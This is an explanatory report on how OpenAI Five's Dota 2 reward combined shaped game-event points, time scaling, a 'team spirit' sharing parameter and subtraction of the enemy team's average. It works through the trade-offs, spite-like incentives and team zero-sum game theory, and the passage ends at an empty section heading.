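# Team spirit and zero-sum reward in OpenAI Five

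## Dota 2, self-play and shaped reward

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI built it from five copies of one neural network, each controlling one player on a team of five. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. OpenAI trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more.

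OpenAI's engineers blended each player's reward with its teammates' rewards, to a degree set by a number they named team spirit, and subtracted the enemy team's average reward. A player therefore gained when its teammates did well and lost when its opponents did well. To judge what behaviour this encourages, readers need to know something about the game, how the program practised, and why OpenAI rewarded it for anything besides winning.

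### The game

Two teams of five start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and defensive towers stand along them. Computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march steadily down the lanes and attack any enemy unit or building they meet. Heroes grow stronger through experience, which they earn when enemy units die nearby, and through gold, which buys items. They receive a little gold as time passes, but earn most of it by killing units and destroying buildings. According to the Dota 2 Wiki, the gold for a creep goes only to its killer, while the gold for a tower goes to the killer's whole team. Each base contains a large building called the Ancient. The team that destroys the enemy's Ancient wins, even if it has trailed in gold and kills all game.

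OpenAI Five played a slightly reduced version of Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the program supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI excluded a few items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and the order in which heroes improved their abilities. The neural network handled movement, fighting and nearly everything else.

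### Learning by self-play

In the standard reinforcement learning loop, described in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an agent observes its environment and picks an action, then the environment changes and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

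OpenAI Five's policy was a network with about 159 million parameters. It computed a probability for each action open to a hero from the history of that hero's observations. Five copies of the network, all with the same parameters, controlled the team's five heroes, and an extra input to each copy identified its hero. The copies received almost identical observations because Dota teammates share what they see, but each kept its own running memory of the game. OpenAI (2018) stressed in a post introducing the system that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel, but the final version did pool part of the processed observations across the five copies.

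A reward that one hero earned changed the parameters that all the heroes used, which affects what words like "selfish" can mean here. If OpenAI rewarded each hero only for its own gold, the result was one policy that pursued gold for whichever hero it controlled, rather than five rival players.

OpenAI Five trained through self-play, in which a policy plays against current or past copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the learner does. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were included to prevent what OpenAI called strategy collapse, in which a policy learns a narrow way to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against anything else. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always trains against the last winner can cycle through the same three moves forever. OpenAI gave each past version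 a score that fell whenever the current policy beat it, and selected low-scoring versions less often, so the games against past versions concentrated on those that were still hard to beat.

Berner and colleagues argue for the 80/20 mix but report no run without it. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game much simpler than Dota 2, found that training against the current policy alone did slightly better than training against saved past versions, with scores of 90.1% and 88.7% in one comparison. But those runs were short, whereas OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and according to the study, varied opponents may make a policy more robust over longer training.

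In 80% of games, one set of parameters controlled all ten heroes, so any habit the policy acquired appeared on both sides at once. These games matter more for reward than the other 20%.

### The match record and the TrueSkill scale

By June 2018 OpenAI Five had beaten several amateur teams and won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team. In August it lost twice at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that paiN Gaming, a professional team, won in about 51 minutes, and a group of Chinese star players won in 45. Eight months later OpenAI Five beat OG twice, in 38 and 21 minutes.

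OpenAI (2019) attributed the turnaround to eight times more training compute. By then, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. It used both team spirit and the subtraction of enemy reward before it lost in Vancouver, so its later victories alone are not evidence that either adjustment helped.

Matches against people were too rare to steer the training, so OpenAI relied on an automatic rating called TrueSkill. Dedicated machines played the newest version against a pool of 83 reference agents of known strength and updated its rating from the results. On OpenAI's scale, an agent that acts at random is rated 0, a simple scripted program that can defeat beginners is rated about 105, and the version that beat OG is rated 254. An agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games, and one rated 10 points above wins about 85%. Four training runs with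 identical settings differed from one another by about 2 points, so differences of about that size or smaller can reasonably be ignored.

TrueSkill is calculated only from wins and losses. This makes it a useful check on the reward, because a policy cannot raise its rating by collecting gold that does not help it win. For the same reason, a higher rating does not show whether a team got stronger by helping its own members or by obstructing its opponents.

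### Why OpenAI paid for more than winning

The obvious reward for Dota, a single score at the end that is positive for a win and zero or negative for a loss, would be hard to learn from because the game is so long. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 actions per hero in a 45-minute match. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. One result would have to be used to evaluate some 100,000 choices by the five heroes together, even though most of those choices hardly mattered and a losing team will have made plenty of good ones.

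The credit assignment problem is working out which actions caused a reward. Pignatelli (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the difficulty to feedback that is noisy and delayed and carries little information about causes, so a lucky outcome is hard to tell from the result of a good decision.

Discounting further weakened the learning signal from winning. OpenAI's small-scale experiments normally used a time horizon of 180 seconds, so the weight of a future reward shrank by a factor of about 2.7 for every three minutes of delay. Over a 45-minute game, the weight falls to less than a millionth, and a win would have counted for almost nothing in the opening minutes. When OpenAI tried rewarding only wins, it lengthened the horizon to an hour, at which a win 45 minutes away keeps a little under half its value.

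With that change the policy did learn, to OpenAI's surprise. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the scripted program, though it needed far more games than a policy with richer rewards. Its opening play was weak, but it had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game. OpenAI had found much the same in an earlier test with its one-against-one Dota bot, which trained about ten times more slowly on wins alone and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for its best bot. Those two ratings are not comparable with the full team's figures. A reward for winning can therefore teach Dota up to a point, but very slowly, and OpenAI's full-size run was already taking months.

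To solve this, OpenAI used shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate events to the reward for winning. It rewarded heroes for gaining gold and experience and for damaging enemy buildings, and penalized them for dying. The team drew up the list at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with Dota, and made only minor changes afterwards. A hero that killed a creep could learn from the gold a moment later instead of waiting for the end of the match.

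Shaped reward can steer a policy toward something other than winning. Theorists have proved that one family of shaping schemes, called potential-based, leaves the best policy unchanged. Berner and colleagues modelled their list loosely on that family and state that the guarantee does not cover it, so in principle the policy that earned the most points might not have been the one that won the most games.

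Teammates make the credit problem harder. When five heroes act at once and a tower falls, the training procedure has to separate the heroes that brought it down from those that were doing something irrelevant elsewhere. If every hero receives the same reward, those that didn't contribute are rewarded for whatever they were doing. This error averages out over enough games, but until then it adds noise to the learning signal.

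Researchers who train teams of language models are still working on how to credit each agent for its part in a shared result. *COSAC* (2026) gives a small example in which four agents answer a multiple-choice question in turn, some of them correctly, and the team earns a reward of 0.5. A method with one shared signal converted that reward into a value of −0.016 for all four agents, which teaches them very little. COSAC's own method estimates each agent's separate contribution and gave values from −0.109 to +0.138, in line with whether each agent had chosen well. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result it would have had without a given agent. OpenAI Five's heroes began training with mostly individual rewards, and OpenAI raised the shared portion as they improved, without making this kind of comparison.

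### When both teams can profit

Zhang and colleagues call a game zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies. Dota meets this definition if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, because exactly one team's Ancient falls in each game. Anything that improves one team's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

Gold is different because both teams can collect it at once. Suppose the teams spend five minutes killing creeps in separate parts of the map, and each collects 3,000 gold. Neither is much closer to winning, since the other has grown at the same rate. Yet a shaped reward that simply rewards gold would benefit every hero who collected it. A situation like this, in which both teams can gain reward at the same time, is called positive-sum. At OpenAI's basic rate, a hero earned 6 points for 1,000 gold, more than the 5 points for winning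 the game.

Self-play could in theory make such a truce easier to reach, since a policy that let the enemy kill creeps undisturbed would usually face a copy of itself that did the same. Two such teams might prolong the game and both accumulate gold. It is far from certain that training would have led there, because each hero's actions were still judged by that hero's own reward, killing enemy heroes also brought in gold, and a side that broke the truce might well have profited. OpenAI nevertheless said it deducted the enemy's average reward to keep its agents from discovering positive-sum situations. It described no run in which the bots had actually reached a truce.

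Berner and colleagues write that in a zero-sum game, everything that benefits one team necessarily hurts the other. This is true of the chance of winning, but not of gold or most of the other things on OpenAI's list of rewards. Subtracting the other team's reward was therefore necessary to make the points zero-sum as well.

The subtraction also let a hero increase its reward by stopping an opponent from collecting, even if it collected nothing itself. Team spirit meanwhile rewarded the hero for a teammate's gold as well as its own, and at the highest setting weighted the two equally. OpenAI introduced the subtraction to keep the reward faithful to the game and team spirit to handle credit assignment among teammates, but the policy trained under both at once. Does a reward that is shared inside a team and set against another team select only for skill at winning, or also for a readiness to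 sacrifice for one's own side and to accept losses in order to harm the other?

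## How OpenAI Five's reward was calculated

OpenAI calculated each hero's reward in four steps. The hero first earned points for events in the game, and a scaling factor then reduced the points for later events. Next, team spirit replaced part of each hero's points with the team's average. Finally, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average.

### Points for game events

Berner and colleagues list every event that gave a hero points or took them away. These points make up the hero's raw reward, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). "Solo" events counted only for the hero involved. "Team" events counted in full for each of the team's five heroes, wherever they were on the map.

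| Event | Points | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Damaging the enemy Ancient, from full health to none | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower (the outermost in a lane) | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a second-tier tower | 3 | Team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Team |
| Destroying a fourth-tier tower (beside the Ancient) | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
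| Destroying a barracks, which strengthens the attackers' creeps | 6 | Team |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | Team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item guarded by the monster Roshan | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items to heroes | −2 | Team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Spending gold without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Solo |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | Solo |
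| Gaining or losing health | 2 for the full bar | Solo |
| Gaining or losing mana, which powers abilities | 0.75 for the full bar | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Landing the killing blow on an enemy creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | Solo |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Solo |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of −0.6 because the kill also earns points through the gold and experience it brings, and OpenAI considered that combined reward very high. If a kill brought 300 gold and 300 experience, for example, the hero would earn 1.8 points for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, leaving 1.8 after the penalty. The −0.16 penalty for killing a creep has the same purpose and leaves a net reward of about 0.4.

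Health counted for more when a hero had little of it left. Under OpenAI's formula, a hero lost about 0.56 points when it fell from full health to half, and about 1.44 when it lost the other half. It then lost another point for dying. OpenAI chose this health formula at the start and never tuned it. A hero kept its points for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

Denying means killing a creep on one's own side before an enemy can. Kollortz explains in *Open AI 5*, a student report from Heidelberg University, that this keeps the enemy heroes from earning the creep's gold and reduces the experience they get. So a hero already earned a small reward for depriving its opponents, before OpenAI subtracted anything to make the reward zero-sum.

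OpenAI added the lane penalty after noticing that its heroes tended to gather in one lane and fight as a group of five, which gave up the gold and experience available elsewhere. In each training game, it randomly assigned every hero to some of the lanes and penalized it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. A minute in the wrong lane reduced a hero's reward by 9 points, more than the reward for winning. When OpenAI later compared training with and without the lane assignments, it found that they provided little benefit.

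Most of the weights hardly changed over the project. Kollortz reproduces a list from 2018 in which destroying a first-tier tower earned a bonus of 0.75 and destroying a barracks earned 2. These bonuses match the final version, in which heroes earned two-thirds of a building's points gradually as it lost health and the last third when it fell. Destroying the Ancient and winning were together worth 10 points in both versions. The reward for a deny fell from 0.2 to 0.15. Kollortz gives the weight for killing a creep as +0.16. Either the plus sign is a misprint or OpenAI later changed it to a minus, since only a negative weight could reduce the reward.

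### Scaling by game time

Heroes become so much stronger during a match that the late game produces far more points than the opening. A hero that struggled to kill one weak creep at the start can often kill several with one stroke by the end. Without a correction, according to Berner and colleagues, training would focus entirely on the later stages and ignore the earlier ones. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

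0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the match began. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.1 after forty-five. A hero that collected 100 gold earned 0.6 points at the start of a match but only 0.06 at minute 45.

The reward for winning kept its full value, so it grew relative to the other rewards as the match went on. At the start of a match, earning about 833 gold gave as much reward as winning, but at minute 45 it took about 8,300 gold. The table lists a higher reward for a barracks than for victory, but half an hour into the game a barracks gave each hero only 1.3 points. The reward for damaging the Ancient also shrank over time, so destroying it at minute 45 gave each hero about half a point on top of the 5 for winning.

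The scaling also rewarded speed. Each hero received 1.35 points if a first-tier tower fell ten minutes into the game and 0.81 if it fell at twenty minutes.

The time scaling depended only on the match clock, whereas discounting depends on how long after an action the reward arrives. Both teams share that clock, so the scaling shrank their rewards by the same factor. OpenAI also normalized the rewards using a running estimate of how widely they varied, so the weights' relative sizes mattered more than their absolute values.

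### Sharing with teammates and subtracting the enemy's average

Team spirit, written τ (tau), is a number from 0 to 1. If ρᵢ is the raw reward of hero i, after any time scaling, and ρ̄ is the average raw reward of the five heroes on its team, then the hero's reward after sharing is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At team spirit 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and at team spirit 1, all five heroes receive the team's average reward. Values in between mix the two. Team spirit changes how the reward is divided within a team but not the team's total.

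OpenAI then subtracted the enemy team's average from each hero's reward:

final reward = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄ − enemy average

Sharing rewards within a team does not change the team's average, so the result is the same whether OpenAI calculated the enemy average before or after applying team spirit. Because OpenAI subtracted the enemy's average from each hero's reward, and not the enemy's total, a team's five heroes together lose exactly what the enemy team earned. The same happens on the other side, so the final rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero.

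Suppose one hero collects 100 gold at the start of a match and nothing else happens. Its raw reward is 0.6, so its team's average is 0.12 and the enemy's average is 0. The final rewards depend on team spirit as follows.

| Team spirit | Hero that collected the gold | Each teammate | Each enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.456 | 0.036 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.096 | −0.12 |
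| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Team spirit determines how much of the 0.6 points each of the five teammates receives. Each enemy loses 0.12 points at every team spirit setting.

Team spirit doesn't affect the reward for destroying a tower, because all five attackers get the same raw reward. For a first-tier tower this is 2.25, so the team's average is also 2.25. Ignoring time scaling, each attacker receives 2.25 and each defender loses 2.25. Winning works the same way. The table has no entry for losing, but the subtraction gives every hero on the losing team −5.

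Raising team spirit therefore made a tower more valuable to an individual hero relative to gold. At team spirit 0, a hero received 2.25 points for either a first-tier tower or 375 gold of its own. At team spirit 1, the team had to collect a total of 1,875 gold for each hero to receive 2.25 points. Berner and colleagues note that at team spirit 1, team rewards are in total five times as large as solo rewards with the same weight. This ratio holds for the team's combined reward at any setting, but at team spirit 1 it also holds for each hero's own reward.

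The subtraction raises a hero's reward when the enemy team's average is negative. In the kill that left the killer with 1.8 points, a victim that went from full health to none and died would have a raw reward of −3. The killer's team would then average 0.36 and the victim's team −0.6. At team spirit 0, the killer receives 2.4 points and each of its teammates 0.6, wherever they are on the map. The victim receives −3.36 and each of its teammates −0.36. At team spirit 1, every hero on the killer's team receives 0.96 and every hero on the victim's team −0.96.

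If all ten heroes collect 100 gold each without fighting, every hero has a raw reward of 0.6. Both teams then average 0.6, so sharing rewards within a team changes nothing, and subtracting the enemy team's average brings every hero's reward to zero. Without the subtraction, each hero would have gained 0.6, which is the kind of positive-sum situation that OpenAI wanted the subtraction to prevent.

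Heroes earned no reward for collecting gold at the same rate as the enemy, but they still had a reason to collect it, because falling behind made their reward negative. If one of the ten heroes stood idle while the other nine collected 100 gold each, its team's average would fall to 0.48. At team spirit 0, the idle hero would receive −0.6, its teammates would receive nothing, and each enemy would receive 0.12.

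At low team spirit, a stretch without fighting could still give some heroes a positive reward. Suppose each team collects 500 gold, with 300 going to one hero and 50 to each of the others. Both teams average 0.6 points per hero. At team spirit 0, the richest hero on each side would finish with 1.2 points and the other eight heroes with −0.3 each. At team spirit 0.3, the figures would be 0.84 and −0.21. All ten would receive zero only at team spirit 1. Subtracting the opposing team's average made the ten rewards sum to zero at every setting, but below team spirit 1, two opposing heroes could both receive positive rewards while their teammates received negative ones. It is unclear whether this affected training, since the same network controlled the rich heroes and the poor ones.

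### Why team spirit started low

Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, meaning a fully shared reward, so that heroes would choose the actions that were best for the whole team. They started with a lower value to reduce gradient variance.

The gradient is an estimate, calculated from a batch of games, of how to adjust the network's parameters to earn more reward. If this estimate varies widely between batches, many of the adjustments work against each other and learning slows. Sharing rewards increases this variation. At team spirit 1, a hero that wanders about while a teammate collects 100 gold receives the same 0.12 points as the teammate. At team spirit 0.3, the teammate receives 0.456 points and the wanderer 0.036. According to Berner and colleagues, the lower setting gave heroes a clearer reward for improving their own mechanical and tactical skill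 in fights.

Low team spirit could not remove all of this noise, because the enemy team's rewards were still subtracted. Even at team spirit 0, a hero lost 0.12 points whenever any of its five opponents collected 100 gold, including opponents it had no chance of stopping. OpenAI does not appear to have phased the subtraction in. During its simplified second training run, it changed only four settings: team spirit, the time horizon, the learning rate and a bonus for trying varied actions.

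Brooke Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, told Quartz in 2018 that as the team's reward came to count for more, the bots "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another". This was an impression from watching training, and the bots were also gaining practice as team spirit rose, so either or both could have caused the change.

### How OpenAI raised team spirit during training

OpenAI has published three schedules for team spirit. Its June 2018 post says that it raised team spirit gradually from 0 to 1 over training. "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives a range of 0.3 to 1.0 for the run that produced the team that beat OG, and 0.3 to 0.8 for Rerun, a second run trained from scratch in 2019 to check that OpenAI's final code and settings would reproduce the result.

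The 2018 schedule differs because it belonged to an earlier model. The June post described the system as of 6 June 2018. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, that system played only matches in which both teams used the same five heroes. In a post about an exhibition match that August, OpenAI (2018) listed the 6 June model separately from the newer one, which had used about three times as much computation and had been training since 9 June. Berner and colleagues give a different starting date for the run that beat OG, 30 June, but it is also later than 6 June. After beating OG, OpenAI wrote that the winning version had trained continuously since June 2018, through changes to both the network and the game.

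In Rerun, team spirit stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, until the policy had reached a TrueSkill of 210. OpenAI then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to continue to 1.0, a fully shared reward, but ended the run first because Rerun had already overtaken the original. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

Team spirit did reach 1.0 in the run that beat OG. Berner and colleagues do not give the date, but they mention that team spirit was already at 1 when they added the item Divine Rapier, a change they logged on 28 November 2018. The team that beat OG in April 2019 had therefore trained for at least four and a half months with its solo rewards split equally among all five heroes.

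When OpenAI first introduced team spirit, it picked one of four values at random for each practice game and gave the network an input showing which one applied. The engineers hoped that mixing very selfless and very selfish games would expose the policy to different styles of play. They soon decided that this was not helping and fixed the input at one value, but 128 parameters connected with it remained in the network.

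One of the engineers later discovered by accident that setting those leftover parameters to zero made the policy stronger. The altered version won about 55% of its games, although its shaped reward was about the same as before. Berner and colleagues believe training had not found this improvement because it adjusted the network to increase shaped reward.

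## What the formula makes each hero value

Training favoured actions that raised a hero's final reward, so the reward formula determined which trades were worth making. For example, a hero might give up some gold to save a teammate or to keep an enemy from collecting more. OpenAI published the formula but did not spell out these trade-offs, so this report derives the weights, exchange rates and worked examples below from the formula.

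### Weights on teammates and enemies

A hero's own raw reward enters the formula twice. The hero keeps a share of 1 − τ directly and gets back a fifth of τ through the team average, for a total of 1 − 0.8τ. A teammate's raw reward enters only through the team average, and an enemy's only through the subtraction:

final reward = (1 − 0.8τ) × own raw reward + (τ/5) × teammates' total − (1/5) × enemies' total

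The table gives these weights at four settings. The last two columns show how much an enemy would have to lose, or a teammate gain, to offset a hero giving up one point of its own.

| Team spirit | Weight on itself | Weight on each teammate | Weight on each enemy | Enemy loss needed | Teammate gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 5 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
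| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The ten final rewards sum to zero for every value of τ, because each raw point a hero earns adds a total of 1 to its own team's final rewards and subtracts a total of 1 from the enemy team's. The hero gains 1 − 0.8τ, each of its four teammates gains τ/5, and each of the five enemies loses 1/5.

As team spirit rises from 0 to 1, the weight on a hero's own reward falls from 1 to 0.2, while the weight on an enemy's reward stays the same. Harming an enemy therefore becomes five times as valuable to the hero relative to its own reward. Helping a teammate also becomes more valuable, but it is worth less than harming an enemy until team spirit reaches 1, where the two are equal. At 0.3, the setting for the first 13 days of Rerun, taking a point from an enemy was worth more than three times as much to a hero as giving a point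 to a teammate.

Harm to an enemy counted only if it lowered the enemy's raw reward. Heroes kept their points for gold they later lost, so making an enemy lose gold it already had did not count, but preventing it from earning more did. Harm to the whole enemy team counted in full, because the five enemies' weights of 0.2 add up to 1. Stopping the enemy from destroying a first-tier tower was therefore worth as much to a hero as destroying one.

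### Giving up 50 gold to cost an enemy 100

Suppose that at the start of a match a hero abandons 50 gold to chase an enemy away from 100 gold. The hero gives up 0.3 points and the enemy misses out on 0.6. The hero's final reward changes by

−0.3 × (1 − 0.8τ) + 0.6/5 = −0.18 + 0.24τ

| Team spirit | Hero making the trade | Each teammate | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.108 | 0.102 | 0.30 |
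| 0.75 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The team as a whole gains 0.3 points at every level of team spirit. The level only affects whether the hero that takes the loss shares in the gain, which happens when team spirit is above 0.75.

Without the enemy subtraction, the same trade would lose the hero 0.3 points at team spirit 0 and 0.06 at team spirit 1. With the subtraction but team spirit at 0, it would still lose the hero 0.18. The hero therefore has a reason to make a trade of this size only when both adjustments apply.

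### Good play or spite?

Spite means accepting a loss in order to impose one on someone else. The trade fits that definition in raw reward, since the hero and its enemy both end up with less gold, but it increases the hero's final reward at team spirit 1. Whether the trade counts as spite therefore depends on which measure reflects what is at stake.

In Dota, only winning matters, and gold is useful because it gives one team an advantage over the other. At team spirit 1, a hero will give up a point whenever that makes the enemy lose more than a point. This is sensible for a team trying to get ahead, and no more spiteful than a chess player giving up a knight to capture a rook. At lower settings, the hero passes up some of these trades. On this view, raising team spirit made heroes more willing to accept losses for the team, but no more hostile than winning required.

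Early in training, when team spirit was low, the formula rewarded a hero more for obstructing enemies than for helping teammates. With team spirit at 0.3, a hero who helps a teammate collect 100 gold at the start of a match earns 0.036 points, while one who stops an enemy from collecting 100 gold earns 0.12, even though both actions change the gap between the teams equally. OpenAI could have removed this bias by multiplying the subtracted term by team spirit as well, but then the rewards would not have summed to zero until team spirit reached 1.

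Making the points zero-sum also did not make them equivalent to winning. Suppose that half an hour into a match, one team is earning 500 more gold per hero per minute than the other. At team spirit 1, this lead gives each of its heroes about 0.65 points a minute. Each hero loses a little under 0.5 points if the team postpones victory by a minute, assuming the 840-second time horizon that OpenAI eventually used. So although the subtraction removed the two teams' common interest in a long match, the leading team could in principle still gain by stalling. OpenAI did not report that its bots stalled, and the second game against OG lasted only 21 minutes.

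The case for calling the trade spite is much stronger when the real stakes are not zero-sum. The trade above leaves the two sides with 150 less gold in total, which is harmless in Dota because the gold is worthless once the match ends. But suppose someone used the same formula to train two fleets of delivery robots, with points for parcels delivered. A robot could then gain reward by abandoning 50 parcels to block a rival from delivering 100, and 150 customers would not get their parcels.

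If both fleets did this, each would deliver 150 fewer parcels, but at team spirit 1 every robot's final reward would still be zero. At any team spirit, changing all ten raw rewards by the same amount leaves every final reward unchanged. Agents trained this way therefore have no incentive to pursue a gain or avoid a loss that everyone shares equally. The economist Mark Schaffer found a similar effect in evolutionary models of small populations, where doing better than one's rivals can matter more than doing well in absolute terms.

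The first reading seems right for Dota. But the formula rewards the same trade in both settings, so learning the trade from these points alone would not teach a policy when it is destructive.

### Why subtracting the enemy's reward is different from subtracting a baseline

Reinforcement learning programs routinely subtract a baseline from the reward without changing what the agent learns to value. In OpenAI Five, the baseline was the network's prediction of how much reward to expect from each situation, and training scored an action by how far the result exceeded that prediction.

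A baseline doesn't change which action is best because it is the same whichever action the agent picks. Its expected contribution to the gradient is the baseline multiplied by the sum of the changes in all the action probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so those changes add up to zero. The baseline makes the learning signal less noisy without changing its average direction.

A hero can influence the enemy team's average reward, which is subtracted from its own. When an enemy collects 100 gold out of the hero's reach, the hero loses 0.12 points whatever it does, so the subtraction only adds noise. If the hero can hold the enemy to 50 gold by harassing it, the hero loses only 0.06 points, so the harassment is worth 0.06 points.

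School grades work the same way. Subtracting a fixed 50 marks from every student's score doesn't change students' incentives, but subtracting the average score of the class next door gives them a reason to disrupt its lessons.

### One network on both sides

In most training games the same network controlled all ten heroes, so its total final reward was always zero and training could not raise it. Training made an action more likely when the hero that took it did better than the network had predicted.

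At team spirit 1, a hero that makes the 50-gold trade gains 0.06 points, so training makes the trade more common. But every hero runs on the same parameters, so heroes on both sides soon make the trade, and their gains cancel out without increasing the network's total reward. Heroes now face this kind of harassment in every game, which gives them an incentive to learn ways of resisting it.

Training selected behaviours, so "spiteful", like "selfish", can only describe what a hero tends to do in a given situation. In natural selection among rival animals, by contrast, a harmful trait spreads because its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours. The games against older versions were closer to a contest between rivals, because in those games the current network could come out ahead overall.

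Team spirit matters even though one network controls the whole team, because training credited each hero's reward to that hero's own actions. Suppose a hero gives up 0.1 points so that a teammate can gain 0.6, leaving the team better off by 0.5. At team spirit 0, the giver's reward falls by 0.1, so the gift becomes less likely. The teammate's extra reward only reinforces whatever the teammate was doing. At team spirit 1, the giver gains 0.1 and the gift becomes more likely.

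### Team spirit 1 as a two-team zero-sum game

At team spirit 1, all five teammates receive the same reward, and each enemy receives the opposite. Game theorists call this a two-team zero-sum game, and in such a game anything that hurts one side helps the other equally. When each side has one player, John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each player has a perfect strategy, one that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. The two guarantees match, so neither player gains by learning the other's strategy in advance.

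Teams complicate this because their members may fail to coordinate. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a team whose members can communicate without limits amounts to a single player, so the minimax theorem applies again. Without unlimited communication, the theorem may not hold.

*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describes a game in which two teammates and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails for a penny. The team earns 1 if all three pennies match and 0 otherwise. If the teammates commit to their strategies first and randomize separately, their best strategy is for each to toss a fair coin. They both get heads a quarter of the time and both get tails a quarter of the time, so they earn 1/4 on average whatever the opponent chooses. If the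 opponent commits first, its best strategy is also to toss a fair coin, and the teammates can then earn 1/2 on average by both always choosing heads. The team's average therefore depends on which side commits first, whereas the order never matters in a zero-sum game between two single players. If the teammates could share one coin toss, they would average 1/2 in either order.

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) analysed how well a team can do against a single opponent when its members can plan together beforehand but must randomize separately during play. Their solution, the team-maxmin equilibrium, starts from the combination of strategies that gives the team the best possible worst case. In the penny game, that means two fair coins. Iimura (2024) reports in *On the team-maxmin equilibria* that they proved such a combination always exists in finite games and always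 forms part of a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also proved that no other equilibrium is better for the team.

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for a team than the team-maxmin equilibrium. Even with identical rewards, teammates can get stuck in a poor routine that none of them can improve alone, although a joint change would help them all.

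Dota is harder still because it has five players on each side. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani found that the minimax guarantee fails for two teams of equal size whenever each has more than one player. They measured the failure by the duality gap, which is the advantage a team gets from committing to its strategy last. For teams of five whose members each choose between two actions, their formula gives a gap of 1.875, which is close to its limit of 2 as teams grow.

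Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in these games, even with only two players on each side, is as hard as finding one in games with no zero-sum structure. They say this explains an earlier finding that certain natural learning algorithms fail to converge in team zero-sum games. So OpenAI had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would settle on an equilibrium, even with fully shared rewards.

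OpenAI Five was probably better coordinated than the teammates with the pennies. Its heroes chose their actions separately but ran the same network on almost the same observations. Farina notes that teammates can coordinate using any signal they all see, even a clock. The heroes' shared view of the match could have served as that signal.

Below team spirit 1, the ten rewards still sum to zero, but teammates no longer want exactly the same thing. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team Games* (Zhang, 2025) illustrates the problem with two teammates who each choose whether to dare or back down. If both back down, each receives 6. If only one dares, the darer receives 7 and the other receives 2. If both dare, each receives 0.

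With separate payoffs, each teammate is tempted to dare, because a lone darer gets 7 and each gets only 6 if both back down. If both dare, they get nothing. Under OpenAI's sharing formula, applied to a team of two, a lone darer would receive 7 − 2.5τ, where τ is team spirit, assuming the choice doesn't affect the enemy. At team spirit 1, which averages the teammates' payoffs, that is 4.5, so both back down. Backing down together becomes stable once team spirit reaches 0.4, so in this example a setting of 0.3 would leave the conflict in place and 0.8 would remove it.

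Zhang also shows that any two-player game can be converted into a zero-sum game in which the two players form a team against a third. We can therefore infer very little about whether teammates' interests agree from the fact that everyone's rewards sum to zero. OpenAI's subtraction made the two teams' rewards sum to zero, but only team spirit aligned teammates' interests.

### Why the shaping guarantees do not apply

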